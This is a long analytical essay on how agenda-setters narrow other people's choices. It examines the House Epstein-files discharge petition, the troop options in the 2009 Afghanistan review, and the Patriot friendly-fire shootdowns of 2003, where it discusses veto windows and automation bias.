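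By the end of September the petition was one signature short. Adelita Grijalva, a Democrat from Arizona who supported it, had won a special election on September 23, but she could not sign until she took the oath of office. Members had last met on September 19. According to Medill on the Hill (2025), Speaker Mike Johnson kept the House out of session through the 43-day government shutdown that followed. Grijalva took the oath on November 12, 50 days after her election, and signed the petition that day.

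She told NPR that her support for the petition had played a part in the delay, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. Johnson denied this and said he would swear her in when the House returned. But according to an Associated Press report carried by WQEL, he had sworn in two Republicans earlier that year while the House was not in legislative session. So he could have acted sooner, though this does not prove why he waited.

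Johnson also controlled the second cause of delay, the House's absence. If Grijalva had taken the oath in September, the petition might have reached 218 signatures sooner, but the House would still have had to return before voting on the bill.

While the petition had 217 signatures, its opponents could hope that someone would withdraw. One withdrawal would have left it short even after Grijalva signed, so each extra day gave them another chance. Once she added the 218th signature, no one could withdraw. The Signal's *Arizona Democrat sworn in, immediately signs Epstein files petition* (2025) reported that Johnson had already promised a vote if the petition reached 218. He then held the vote earlier than the rules required.

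On November 18, six days after she signed, the House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1. The petition had been one signature short for 50 days. At least 209 of the members who voted yes had not signed it. Many Republicans evidently wanted to avoid both publicly defying the Speaker by signing and publicly opposing the release of the files by voting no. They could avoid both only while there was no vote.

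The final count overstates the bill's support in September, because President Trump dropped his opposition two days before the vote. He then signed the bill into law. The leaders had gained time in which somebody might withdraw, but they could not prevent the vote once the petition had 218 signatures and they had no majority to block it another way.

### Cox and McCubbins on keeping bills off the floor

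Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins developed a theory of this kind of gatekeeping in *Legislative Leviathan* (1993) and *Setting the Agenda* (2005). They compare a majority party to a cartel whose members give their leaders control over the agenda. The leaders' first duty is to block votes on bills that most of the party opposes, which Cox and McCubbins call *negative agenda control*. Positive agenda control, the power to bring the party's own bills to a vote, is harder to use when the party is divided.

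Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100, with existing policies spread evenly along it. The House's median member wants 50, the majority party's wants 55, and the minority party's wants 35. If members can amend freely, any bill that reaches the floor moves policy to 50.

The majority party's median member dislikes this move when the existing policy is between 50 and 60, because 50 is farther from 55 than the existing policy is. The party's leaders therefore keep those policies off the floor and allow votes on the rest. The minority party cannot block votes on policies between 20 and 50, which its median member would rather keep.

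Cox and McCubbins measure the result with the *roll rate*, the share of votes on which a party is rolled. A party is rolled when most of its members vote against a bill that passes anyway.

| | Majority party's roll rate | Minority party's roll rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy comes to a vote | 10% | 30% |
| Leaders block votes on policies from 50 to 60 | 0% | 33% |

A party is "rolled" when a bill passes even though most of the party's members voted against it. Cox and McCubbins found that since the 1890s, the House majority party has usually been rolled on only a few percent of final votes on bills. The minority party's rate has commonly been a quarter or more.

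Keith Krehbiel objected in *Partisan Roll Rates in a Nonpartisan Legislature* (2007) that the parties' roll rates can differ without gatekeeping. The first row of the table shows why. The House's median member usually belongs to the majority party, so that party's typical member is closer to what the House will pass and loses less often. A majority roll rate near zero is better evidence of gatekeeping than the gap between the parties, but it could also mean that few existing policies lie between 50 and 60, perhaps because earlier Congresses already moved them to 50.

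The vote on the Canada emergency was a roll, since about 210 Republicans opposed the resolution and it passed. The previous 11 months did not affect the roll rate because the House held no vote on the emergency. The roll rate therefore misses non-decisions, and it captures less of what leaders do when they are better at blocking bills.

Almost every Republican voted yes in the Epstein vote, so it did not count as a roll, although the party's leaders had resisted holding it for months. Anyone relying on the roll rate would conclude that the majority party got its way, but members can vote for a measure even when they would have preferred to avoid the vote.

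### Why a majority might limit its own choices

Some control over the schedule is unavoidable. If each of the 435 members could bring one bill to the floor and debate it for an hour, the House would need more than 50 eight-hour days. Unless somebody chose among the bills, important ones would wait behind trivial ones. The National Emergencies Act adds to the problem by letting any member demand floor time on an emergency, and it appears to allow a new attempt every six months.

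Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987) that a chamber may also gain by limiting its own right to amend. In their model, a committee can learn how a policy will work out, but this takes effort. If the chamber can amend the committee's bill, it will use what the committee has learned to get the result it wants, and the committee may decide that the effort is not worthwhile. Under a *closed rule*, which allows no amendments, the committee benefits more from what it learns.

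Suppose the present law will miss the chamber's target by 10, and it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Only an investigation can show which. The chamber's loss is the square of the miss, so it loses 100 if nobody investigates. The committee wants a result 4 above the chamber's target. Without an investigation, the result will miss the committee's target by 6 or 14, for an average loss of 116 by the same measure. Investigating would add 110 to the committee's loss.

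If the chamber can amend the bill, it will use the committee's findings to hit its own target exactly. The law will still miss the committee's target by 4, and the committee will lose 16. Investigating would save the committee 100, which is less than the cost of the investigation, so it does not investigate and the chamber loses 100. Under a closed rule, the committee can write a law that hits its own target and save the full 116, so it investigates. The chamber accepts the bill because it loses only 16 from a miss of 4.

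The benefit depends on the committee and the chamber having fairly similar aims. If the committee wanted a result 12 above the chamber's target, it would propose a law that missed that target by 10, the most the chamber would accept. The chamber would then be no better off than if nobody had investigated.

This argument supports closed rules for bills whose authors have studied the subject. It does not directly support the calendar-day rules, which prevented a vote without giving anybody a reason to learn more. Some Republicans did have an argument about information. Tom McClintock, who described himself as sceptical of tariffs, thought the House should wait because the Supreme Court was expected to rule on their legality by the summer. But members who agreed with him could have voted against the resolution for the time being without stopping everyone else from voting, especially as they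 would probably get another chance within six months.

### Control that a majority can take back

Defenders of the leaders argue more generally that the majority has delegated control of the schedule to them. A majority of the House adopts its rules at the start of each Congress and can change them later, so if it leaves its leaders in control, they act on its behalf. On this view, a member who complains that the Speaker blocked a vote is really complaining that too few colleagues wanted to overrule the Speaker.

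The events of 2025 and 2026 partly support this. The House voted for each calendar-day rule, and the leaders shortened the ban in September when they feared losing. They lost control of the tariff votes as soon as three Republicans refused to extend the ban. The leaders' authority depended closely on members' consent, unlike that of the monitors in Punjab, whom the purchasing officers could not remove.

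A majority will tolerate leaders it disagrees with if overruling them would hurt its members more than giving in. A Republican who tries to overrule them risks angering the party's leaders and perhaps the president, and a discharge petition makes every signer's name public. The leaders can therefore depart from what the majority wants until enough members would rather take those risks than give in. Members who are leaving Congress risk less. When a second petition on the Epstein files reached 218 signatures in 2026, the four Republicans who had signed were all lame ducks, according to ABC Audio's *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026).

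A petition is also easier to complete when the majority is narrow. With 214 Democrats in the House, four Republicans could complete one. With 200 Democrats it would take 18, and the leaders would have more chances to persuade somebody not to sign. The narrow majority helps explain why seven petitions reached 218 signatures between 2023 and January 2026, as many as in the previous four decades by NPR's count. Another, on a veterans' benefit bill, reached 218 in September, according to Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026).

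A majority also needs time to take back control, and the fallback can change before it succeeds. Enhanced subsidies for health insurance were due to expire at the end of December 2025, and Johnson refused to allow a vote on extending them. Four Republicans signed a Democratic petition, which reached 218 signatures on December 17. Because of the required waiting period and the holiday recess, the House did not vote to take the measure from the Rules Committee until January 7, after the subsidies had expired. The motion passed by 221 to 205, according to the bill-tracking site LegiList. An earlier House vote might not have saved the subsidies, because the Senate had rejected a similar extension in December.

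## The 2009 Afghanistan review: a president and the options he was given

A US president can decide alone how many soldiers to send to a war, although Congress has to pay for them. Yet in the autumn of 2009, Barack Obama had trouble getting a real choice about Afghanistan. He repeatedly asked for alternatives to sending 40,000 more troops, but his commanders kept returning to the same plan.

The fullest account is the journalist Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), which draws on meeting notes, memos and more than 100 informants, most of them unnamed. Brookings' *An Obama Story Bob Woodward Doesn't Tell* describes his books as "essentially well informed high-level political soap opera". Many of his informants were White House aides, who had reason to show the president standing up to the generals. His account of who proposed what is therefore more reliable than his account of why they did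 so.

### The request becomes public

The United States had 68,000 troops in Afghanistan that autumn, nearly twice as many as when Obama took office. According to Brookings, the Pentagon had suggested only a few months earlier that this would be enough. Then General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander, wrote a 66-page assessment, which leaked in September. He warned that the threat had outgrown the current strategy and that "we cannot succeed simply by trying harder" (KPBS, 2009).

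By September 24, The Christian Science Monitor's *What next in Afghanistan* reported that McChrystal would probably ask for as many as 40,000 more troops. Obama asked for and received the request about a week later, according to The Washington Times (2009), so the public knew the likely number before he had the document. On October 1, McChrystal gave a speech in London in which he firmly rejected the kind of alternative Obama was still considering. Obama told Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the speech had put him in a box. Mullen replied that nobody had intended this.

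The leak made the fallback worse for Obama, though it did not remove any option. Had the warning stayed private, he could have kept 68,000 troops in place and waited. After the leak, doing so would mean publicly rejecting his own commander's advice, and his opponents could blame any later setback on that decision. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told colleagues that no Democratic president could go against military advice, especially advice he had asked for. Oregon voters accepted large budgets because they feared that the schools would close, while Obama had to fear both a defeat and the blame for it.

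### Five troop levels and one plan

McChrystal presented three options to Obama on October 9: sending 10,000 to 11,000 troops, mainly to train Afghan forces, or sending either 40,000 or 85,000 to protect the population. Press reports differ about the smallest option. ABC News' *The President's 3 Options on Afghanistan Troops* described it as sending no troops, and Common Dreams (2009) as sending 20,000, but both reported that it was labeled "high risk". The label seems to have meant the risk that the mission would fail. It did not cover the risks of a larger force, such as more casualties and a longer war.

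By November 11 the menu had changed. The table combines the options from both dates, as Woodward reports them.

| Additional troops | Main purpose | What happened to the option |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–11,000 | Train Afghan forces | Absent from the November list |
| 20,000 | Half to attack the Taliban, half to train Afghans | Commanders said it would fail |
| 30,000–35,000 | Three brigades, with a decision on a fourth in December 2010 | Obama called it the 40,000 option without the last brigade |
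| 40,000 | Protect the population | McChrystal's recommendation |
| 85,000 | Protect more of the population | Mullen said the troops did not exist |

Placing a preferred option between two unattractive ones makes it look moderate. According to Woodward, the 85,000-troop option was apparently included for this reason. Obama noticed, and at a meeting on October 30 he complained to the heads of the armed services that he had "one option that was framed as three options".

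An alternative can also stay weak because nobody works out the details. Vice President Joe Biden wanted a smaller force that would attack the Taliban and train Afghans, but he could not say how many troops it needed. The White House asked the Pentagon to evaluate the idea, and McChrystal replied in a two-page paper that it would not work. Because Biden's plan had no numbers, nobody could properly compare it with McChrystal's, which came with slides and maps.

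Biden needed military planners, but they worked for people who opposed his idea. General James Cartwright, Mullen's deputy, agreed to help and produced the 20,000-troop option. Mullen told him that the Pentagon would not provide it. Cartwright answered that the law entitled him to give the president independent advice. When Obama heard about the option, he ordered Gates and Mullen to present it.

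When Mullen did so in November, he and the other commanders said 20,000 troops could not accomplish the mission. General David Petraeus, McChrystal's superior, cited a war game held at the Pentagon on October 14. The war game was a four-hour discussion in which Mullen posed questions, and Petraeus had said he knew no way to war-game a counterinsurgency. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, thought it was far from settling the matter, but neither he nor Cartwright was present in November. Obama said he would accept the commanders' word if they had war-gamed it. He later told Woodward that his decisions had not depended on any particular war game.

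One more option can matter even to someone with full authority. Suppose an invented president would most like to send 22,000 troops, and dislikes sending too many as much as sending too few.

| Options he thinks workable | His choice | Distance from 22,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 40,000 | 40,000 | 18,000 |
| 0, 30,000 or 40,000 | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| 0, 20,000, 30,000 or 40,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

In late October, Obama described his position as "40,000 and nothing", which is the first row. He could legally have ordered 22,000, unlike an Oregon voter, who could not write in a different budget. But a number is only useful if somebody has planned what that many troops would do. A commander who says that 20,000 cannot work moves the president from the third row to the second without taking away any of his rights.

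### Experiments on decoys

Psychologists have studied whether adding an unattractive option can make another option more popular. Suppose people are choosing between a restaurant with very good food 20 minutes away and one with ordinary food five minutes away. A third restaurant has good food but is 30 minutes away. It is worse than the first in both food and distance but has better food than the second, so it is *asymmetrically dominated*. Hardly anyone should choose it, and adding it should not make the first restaurant more popular.

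Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, found that such an option, now called a *decoy*, can do exactly that. According to The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice*, they used six kinds of product, including cars, beers and lotteries. Participants saw two options in each category, and then three, with a decoy added to favour one of the original pair. The result violates a principle called *regularity*, which holds that adding an option cannot increase the share of people who choose an existing one:

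share choosing *x* from {*x*, *y*, *z*} ≤ share choosing *x* from {*x*, *y*}

The size of the effect depends on how researchers measure it. If 50 percent of people choose the first restaurant when there is no decoy and 58 percent choose it when its decoy is present, the effect is 8 points. Some experimenters instead compare the share who choose it when its own decoy is present with the share who choose it when the other restaurant's decoy is present. If those shares are 58 and 42 percent, the difference is 16 points, although each decoy has moved only 8 percent of the people.

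Later experiments made the effect look less general. It appeared when researchers described the products with numbers, such as a durability score, but usually disappeared when people could taste the drinks or judged hotel rooms partly from photographs. These researchers doubted that the effect had much practical importance. Wikipedia's *Decoy effect*, however, cites a study that still found it when the options were points on a graph. The article says the effect should hold when the two attributes matter about equally, the decoy is not too undesirable, and people can easily see that another option beats it.

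McChrystal's options were presented as numbers on slides, but they were not decoys in this sense. The 85,000 troops would have protected more people than the 40,000, and the 10,000 would have cost less, so neither alternative was worse than the 40,000 in every respect. The *compromise effect*, a related finding that an option can gain support simply by lying between two extremes, fits better. Even so, an effect on the average shopper is weak evidence of how one president with a large staff and several months to think will choose. Making people consider how much they might regret a choice also reduces or eliminates the decoy effect, according to *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, and a president sending soldiers to war has good reason to consider this.

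Obama saw through the arrangement but was still short of options. If nobody expects to carry out two of three options, the chooser has only one. The experiments measure whether the extra options mislead people, but in 2009 it probably mattered more that they took places workable alternatives could have filled.

### Boxed in or in control

On December 1, Obama announced that he was sending 30,000 more troops and would begin withdrawing them in July 2011.

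People who think the military limited Obama's choices can point out that 30,000 additional troops was a number the commanders could accept. In early October, Petraeus had privately told Senator Lindsey Graham that he wanted 40,000 but his minimum was probably 30,000. Graham advised him to offer as many options as the White House wanted, but to make sure it always kept in mind the number below which the plan would fail. Obama's final number matched Petraeus's minimum. It was also the bottom of the range that Defense Secretary Robert Gates had proposed on October 30, and Gates expected allies to supply at least 5,000 more.

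Gates and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton both supported most of McChrystal's request, which made the request harder to refuse. Late in November, Obama told aides that sending only 10,000 trainers would have been politically easier. One of them, Tom Donilon, warned that Gates might resign over such a decision. The option was specific, but Obama risked losing the strongest member of his national security team if he chose it.

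The other reading gives more weight to how long the troops would stay. On November 11 the military showed Obama a chart in which the additional 40,000 troops arrived over 15 months and US troop levels returned to 68,000 only after six years. He rejected it, and three days later a revised chart showed the return to 68,000 by the spring of 2013, if several optimistic assumptions held. Under the plan he finally adopted, the additional troops would arrive faster, and Donilon expected them to be gone by the end of 2012.

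Obama cut the number of additional troops by a quarter and, by a rough calculation, cut the planned commitment by half. If troop numbers rise and fall in straight lines, the first chart implies about 120,000 additional troop-years (one troop-year is one soldier for one year). An increase of 30,000 that is complete by mid-2010, stays until July 2011 and is fully withdrawn by the end of 2012 implies about 60,000. Obama also rejected McChrystal's plan for 400,000 Afghan soldiers and police, and changed the aim from defeating the Taliban to weakening them.

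Obama had also reduced an earlier request. Inter Press Service reported that the Joint Chiefs had approved sending 30,000 more troops before he took office, but that by February 2009 the Pentagon was preparing to announce only about 16,000.

The withdrawal date was partly the Pentagon's idea. Gates suggested on November 11 that troops could begin to leave after 18 to 24 months. Petraeus accepted July 2011 but would have preferred to base the timing on conditions. Obama fixed the date and announced it but left the pace of withdrawal open. Sapolsky argues in *Obama's War* that the military still saw the commitment as much more open-ended than Obama did, and treated the date as another chance to assess conditions.

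Participants' later statements do not settle the matter. The Gazette's *Finger pushing* reported that the outcome let the military emphasise how much of McChrystal's vision had survived, while some civilian advisers could say they had redrawn it. Marsh (2014), in *Obama's Surge*, concludes that the decision was a political compromise and that officials' positions partly reflected the jobs they held. A compromise is consistent with either account, since a proposer who expects to lose a quarter of her request may ask for more than she needs.

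The planners' early drafts would be better evidence. According to Colonel Brand, McChrystal's team compared troop numbers with the tasks the troops would have to do and arrived at about 43,000. This suggests that the commanders believed in their number, but it does not show whether the 85,000 figure came from the same calculation or whether somebody added it to the slides later. If the drafts contained a plan for 20,000 troops that McChrystal's staff thought workable, the case that they restricted the president's options would be much stronger.

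McChrystal's request for 40,000 troops did not change when the mission narrowed. By October 8 he had redefined "defeating" the Taliban as preventing them from taking over substantial parts of the country. Clinton asked whether he could do that with fewer troops, and he said no. The next day he told Obama that a different mission would need different resources, but presented the same three options. General George Casey, the head of the Army, later said that the narrower aim made a big difference to the number of troops required. The unchanged figure looks suspicious, though McChrystal could answer that 40,000 had never been enough for the broader mission.

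Knowing how many troops Obama wanted before he saw any options would also help. A private note from September favouring 30,000 would suggest that the generals barely changed his decision, while one favouring 10,000 would suggest that they changed it a lot. The available evidence suggests that the military had more influence than Obama over how many troops went, and that he had more influence over how long they were supposed to stay.

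### How a president can get more options

Much of what Obama gained came from people outside the group making the main proposal. Cartwright supplied the 20,000-troop option. The White House budget director, Peter Orszag, estimated that McChrystal's strategy would cost $889 billion over ten years, and Obama used the figure to reject a long commitment. On October 30 Obama met the service chiefs, the first meeting of its kind according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama asks military for options*. Casey told him there that the new aim would need a different number of troops. President George W. Bush had gone further in 2006, when the Pentagon did not give him the advice he wanted about Iraq. He turned to retired generals and think tanks, according to Small Wars Journal.

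An official who gives the president a second source of options may suffer for it, as Cartwright did when his relationship with Mullen deteriorated badly. At the White House's request, the ambassador in Kabul, Karl Eikenberry, sent a cable criticising the troop increase, and Mullen called it a betrayal of the system. Officials who expect this reaction may keep their alternatives to themselves unless the president has already asked for them.

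Asking how the proposers reached a number can be just as useful. The planners had based the target of 400,000 Afghan soldiers and police on a rule of thumb that a counterinsurgency needs one member of the security forces for every 40 to 50 people. They applied it to the whole population of 28.4 million. But the insurgency was mostly in Pashtun areas, and Pashtuns made up about 42 percent of Afghans. Applied to that share, the rule gives roughly 240,000 to 300,000, including foreign troops. General Douglas Lute, who worked for the White House, urged Obama to press the commanders on their figures. Obama asked for evidence that the target was necessary or achievable, got no good answer, and rejected the target.

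The president did less well with the war game because nobody present could challenge the commanders' description of it. A decision-maker who asks for reasons but has nobody to check them may only get a more persuasive version of the proposal, and is then close to rubber-stamping it.

On November 23 Obama instead asked what the commanders would do if Congress refused to pay for the 40,000 troops. McChrystal said he would pull back to the main population centres, train Afghan forces and keep attacking the Taliban's sanctuaries. Cartwright pointed out that this was essentially the 20,000 option. Petraeus thought it would lead to a slow loss, so the answer did not prove that the smaller force would succeed. But in answering, McChrystal described a plan he had no reason to offer while 40,000 was still possible.

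The review lasted about three months, which Brookings considered reasonable. During it, Mullen promised not to ask for more troops again, and Petraeus agreed to send the additional forces by the middle of 2010. Waiting also had drawbacks. The war continued, Obama's approval on Afghanistan fell by 10 points in a month, and former Vice President Dick Cheney accused him of "dithering".

Obama also did not get everything he asked for by waiting. On November 11, Gates acknowledged that the Pentagon owed him another option, but the Pentagon never provided it, and Obama helped design the final plan himself. By November 25, the Pentagon had also requested 4,500 support troops, which Donilon agreed would bring the total back to about 40,000. Obama replied that 30,000 was a "hard cap".

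## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: a few seconds to say no

Obama had three months to ask his commanders for other options. A person supervising an automated system may have only seconds, and the system's designers have usually decided beforehand what she will see and what will happen if she does nothing. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten ways to divide a task between a person and a computer. The study concerned remote-controlled undersea vehicles, but engineers have since applied its scale to aircraft, power stations and weapons. The table paraphrases a later version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

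| Level | What the computer does | What the person still controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Everything |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The choice among them |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | The choice from a shorter menu |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Whether to follow the suggestion |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | A veto |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person | Nothing until afterwards |
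| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Nothing unless she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and its program determines whether to tell her | Nothing unless it tells her |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

From level 2 to level 4, the computer offers the person fewer options. If she stays silent, the computer drops its proposed action at level 5 but carries out the same action at level 6. The time she has to stop it is the *veto window*. In the 1978 version of level 6, the computer informs her in plenty of time to stop the action, while the 2000 version gives her only a restricted time.

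Parasuraman and colleagues also distinguished four tasks: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They separated these because a machine can do more of one than of another. A weapon may need a person's approval to fire even though its computer alone has classified the target.

### Approval and veto

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it.

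Suppose a battery's computer reports 100 incoming missiles, of which 50 are real and 50 are friendly aircraft. In the time available, the operator correctly identifies 60 of them, 30 of each kind, but cannot identify the other 40.

| Design, and what she does when unsure | Missiles engaged | Missiles missed | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, and she stays silent | 30 | 20 | 0 |
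| Veto, and she stays silent | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Approval, and she says yes | 50 | 0 | 20 |

In the first two rows, the operator has the same information, skill and time, and only the fallback differs. The last row shows that requiring approval protects nobody if she approves whatever she has no time to check. A longer window reduces the difference between the designs. If she could work out 98 of the 100, the designs' results would differ for only two.

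Which fallback is better depends on what the unresolved alarms are likely to be. Let *q* be the chance that one of them is a real missile, *M* the harm from failing to fire at a missile, and *A* the harm from firing at a friendly aircraft. Silence costs *qM* on average under approval and (1 − *q*)*A* under a veto, so the veto does less harm when

*qM* > (1 − *q*)*A*

If missing a missile is four times as bad as hitting an aircraft, the veto is better whenever *q* is above 20 percent.

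Patriot's automatic mode came from a system built for a very high *q*. According to Hawley, Patriot's engineers adapted the logic from Safeguard, which the Army designed to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and a missed warhead would do enormous harm. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. The guidance changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and the Army came to trust it.

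### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path met a Patriot battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's radar showed a symbol for such a missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an electronic *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

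The crew could check very little. The battery's equipment for encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the airmen no warning. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The RAF Board of Inquiry thought this picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

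The Board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first radar track and the final classification, but Hawley does not explain the difference.

Waiting a little longer to fire would probably have saved the Tornado. The Board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol was right.

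The crew had less reason to believe the symbol than they knew. The Board found the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile much too broad, because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles available worldwide rather than on the known threat from Iraq. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the only one against a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it suggests that *q* was much lower for the anti-radiation missile symbol than for the ballistic missile symbol.

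The ministry's summary describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests they approved the shot, but it does not name the mode the battery was in. Hawley traces both of Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. It is therefore unclear from the public accounts whether the battery would have fired if the crew had done nothing.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before a battery could fire. In Hawley's account, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This changed the human role from vetoing a launch to something close to approving it, because no missile could leave until somebody made a launcher ready.

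On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

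While the launchers were on standby, they would not fire if the officer did nothing. Once the order made one ready, it would fire unless someone intervened. The officer thought he was keeping his decision open, but he had just given the only approval the system needed to fire. He could still have had the missile aborted in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand because he had not. Hawley considered this unfair and thought the board was judging with hindsight.

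Central Command, which ran the war, published much less. It concluded that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but its summary gave no further detail (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that the command took more than 20 months to release the findings and decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. The account of the standby order therefore depends largely on Hawley, whose team had read documents from the inquiries.

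His account of a false track and the official finding of misidentification can both be true. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. The F/A-18 may therefore have helped create the track that the batteries fired at.

### What the inquiries recommended

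The RAF Board made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who ran operations. The senior officer who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should have its IFF checked after take-off and that any failure should set off a cockpit warning. These measures would mostly keep a friendly aircraft from looking like a missile, but they would not give a Patriot crew more time.

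Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had not been negligent and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The RAF Board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed the rules among the causes. If a crew can follow every rule and still shoot down an ally, the people who wrote the rules and the classification criteria controlled much of the outcome.

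The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called for more operator oversight and control of Patriot, a change that would need new software, displays and training. It described the system's operating protocol as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. A system that mistook only one in 4,500 of those flights for a missile would have raised about as many false alarms as there were real missiles.

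The Air Force had already gone further after the second loss, withdrawing the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers specifically approved a shot. Hawley thought that approval would often take too long against a ballistic missile, and that the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries fired no more missiles in that campaign, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at them, so nobody learned how much damage holding fire without approval would have allowed.

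In 2006 the Army tested a software upgrade and a new coordination centre, which gave the decision to a larger team than the two soldiers in a battery's control van. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too common in the test, and that the crews had been inadequately trained.

By 2003, Patriot's basic design was more than 20 years old. *Machine Failing* argues that the contractors left operators to deal with whatever the software could not handle, and did not test whether operators could do this until it was too late to change the design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI by the advocacy group ARI, makes a similar point about newer weapons. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight "are largely fixed" once a weapon is in service, and calls for certification before the government awards a contract.

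### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Hawley partly blamed it for both losses, and the general who commissioned his study complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". The Army also said in a 2003 briefing that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills operators needed to track aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

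Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Their participants flew a simulated aircraft with gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent of the time for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, participants followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

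Some recent experiments have found no such bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands with 2,854 participants, 1,345 of them civil servants. People were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that the effect varied with experience. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

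The Dutch result is compatible with the 1999 one because the two studies made different comparisons. A person who accepts bad advice as readily from an expert as from software shows no special deference to machines, but she still fails to catch the error. The Dutch participants also faced much less time pressure than a Patriot crew.

Automation bias, strictly defined, is also a doubtful explanation for the loss of the Tornado. Skitka's participants ignored correct gauges, whereas the Patriot crew had almost no evidence to weigh against the symbol and the unanswered query. Telling the crew to be more sceptical would have helped only if it had led them to wait, because the aircraft's changing path was the only contrary evidence they could still get.

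The strict definition may fit better when a supervisor has good information but stops looking at it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) warned that automation was creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

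### When delay kills

A longer veto window carries its own risk, because waiting can let an attack through. In May 1987 the captain of the USS Stark, a US frigate in the Persian Gulf, decided not to engage an Iraqi jet that his ship had been watching. The jet fired two missiles, which killed 37 of his sailors. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud killed 28 Americans at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot failed to track it, according to The Register (2004). That was a software failure rather than a slow decision, but it shows how many people a single missed missile can kill.

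In 2003, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or loss of life. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. A rule that required a long human review might have saved three airmen but led to many more deaths. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks near-autonomous operation is necessary when many missiles arrive together, since operators who insist on checking each missile could be overwhelmed.

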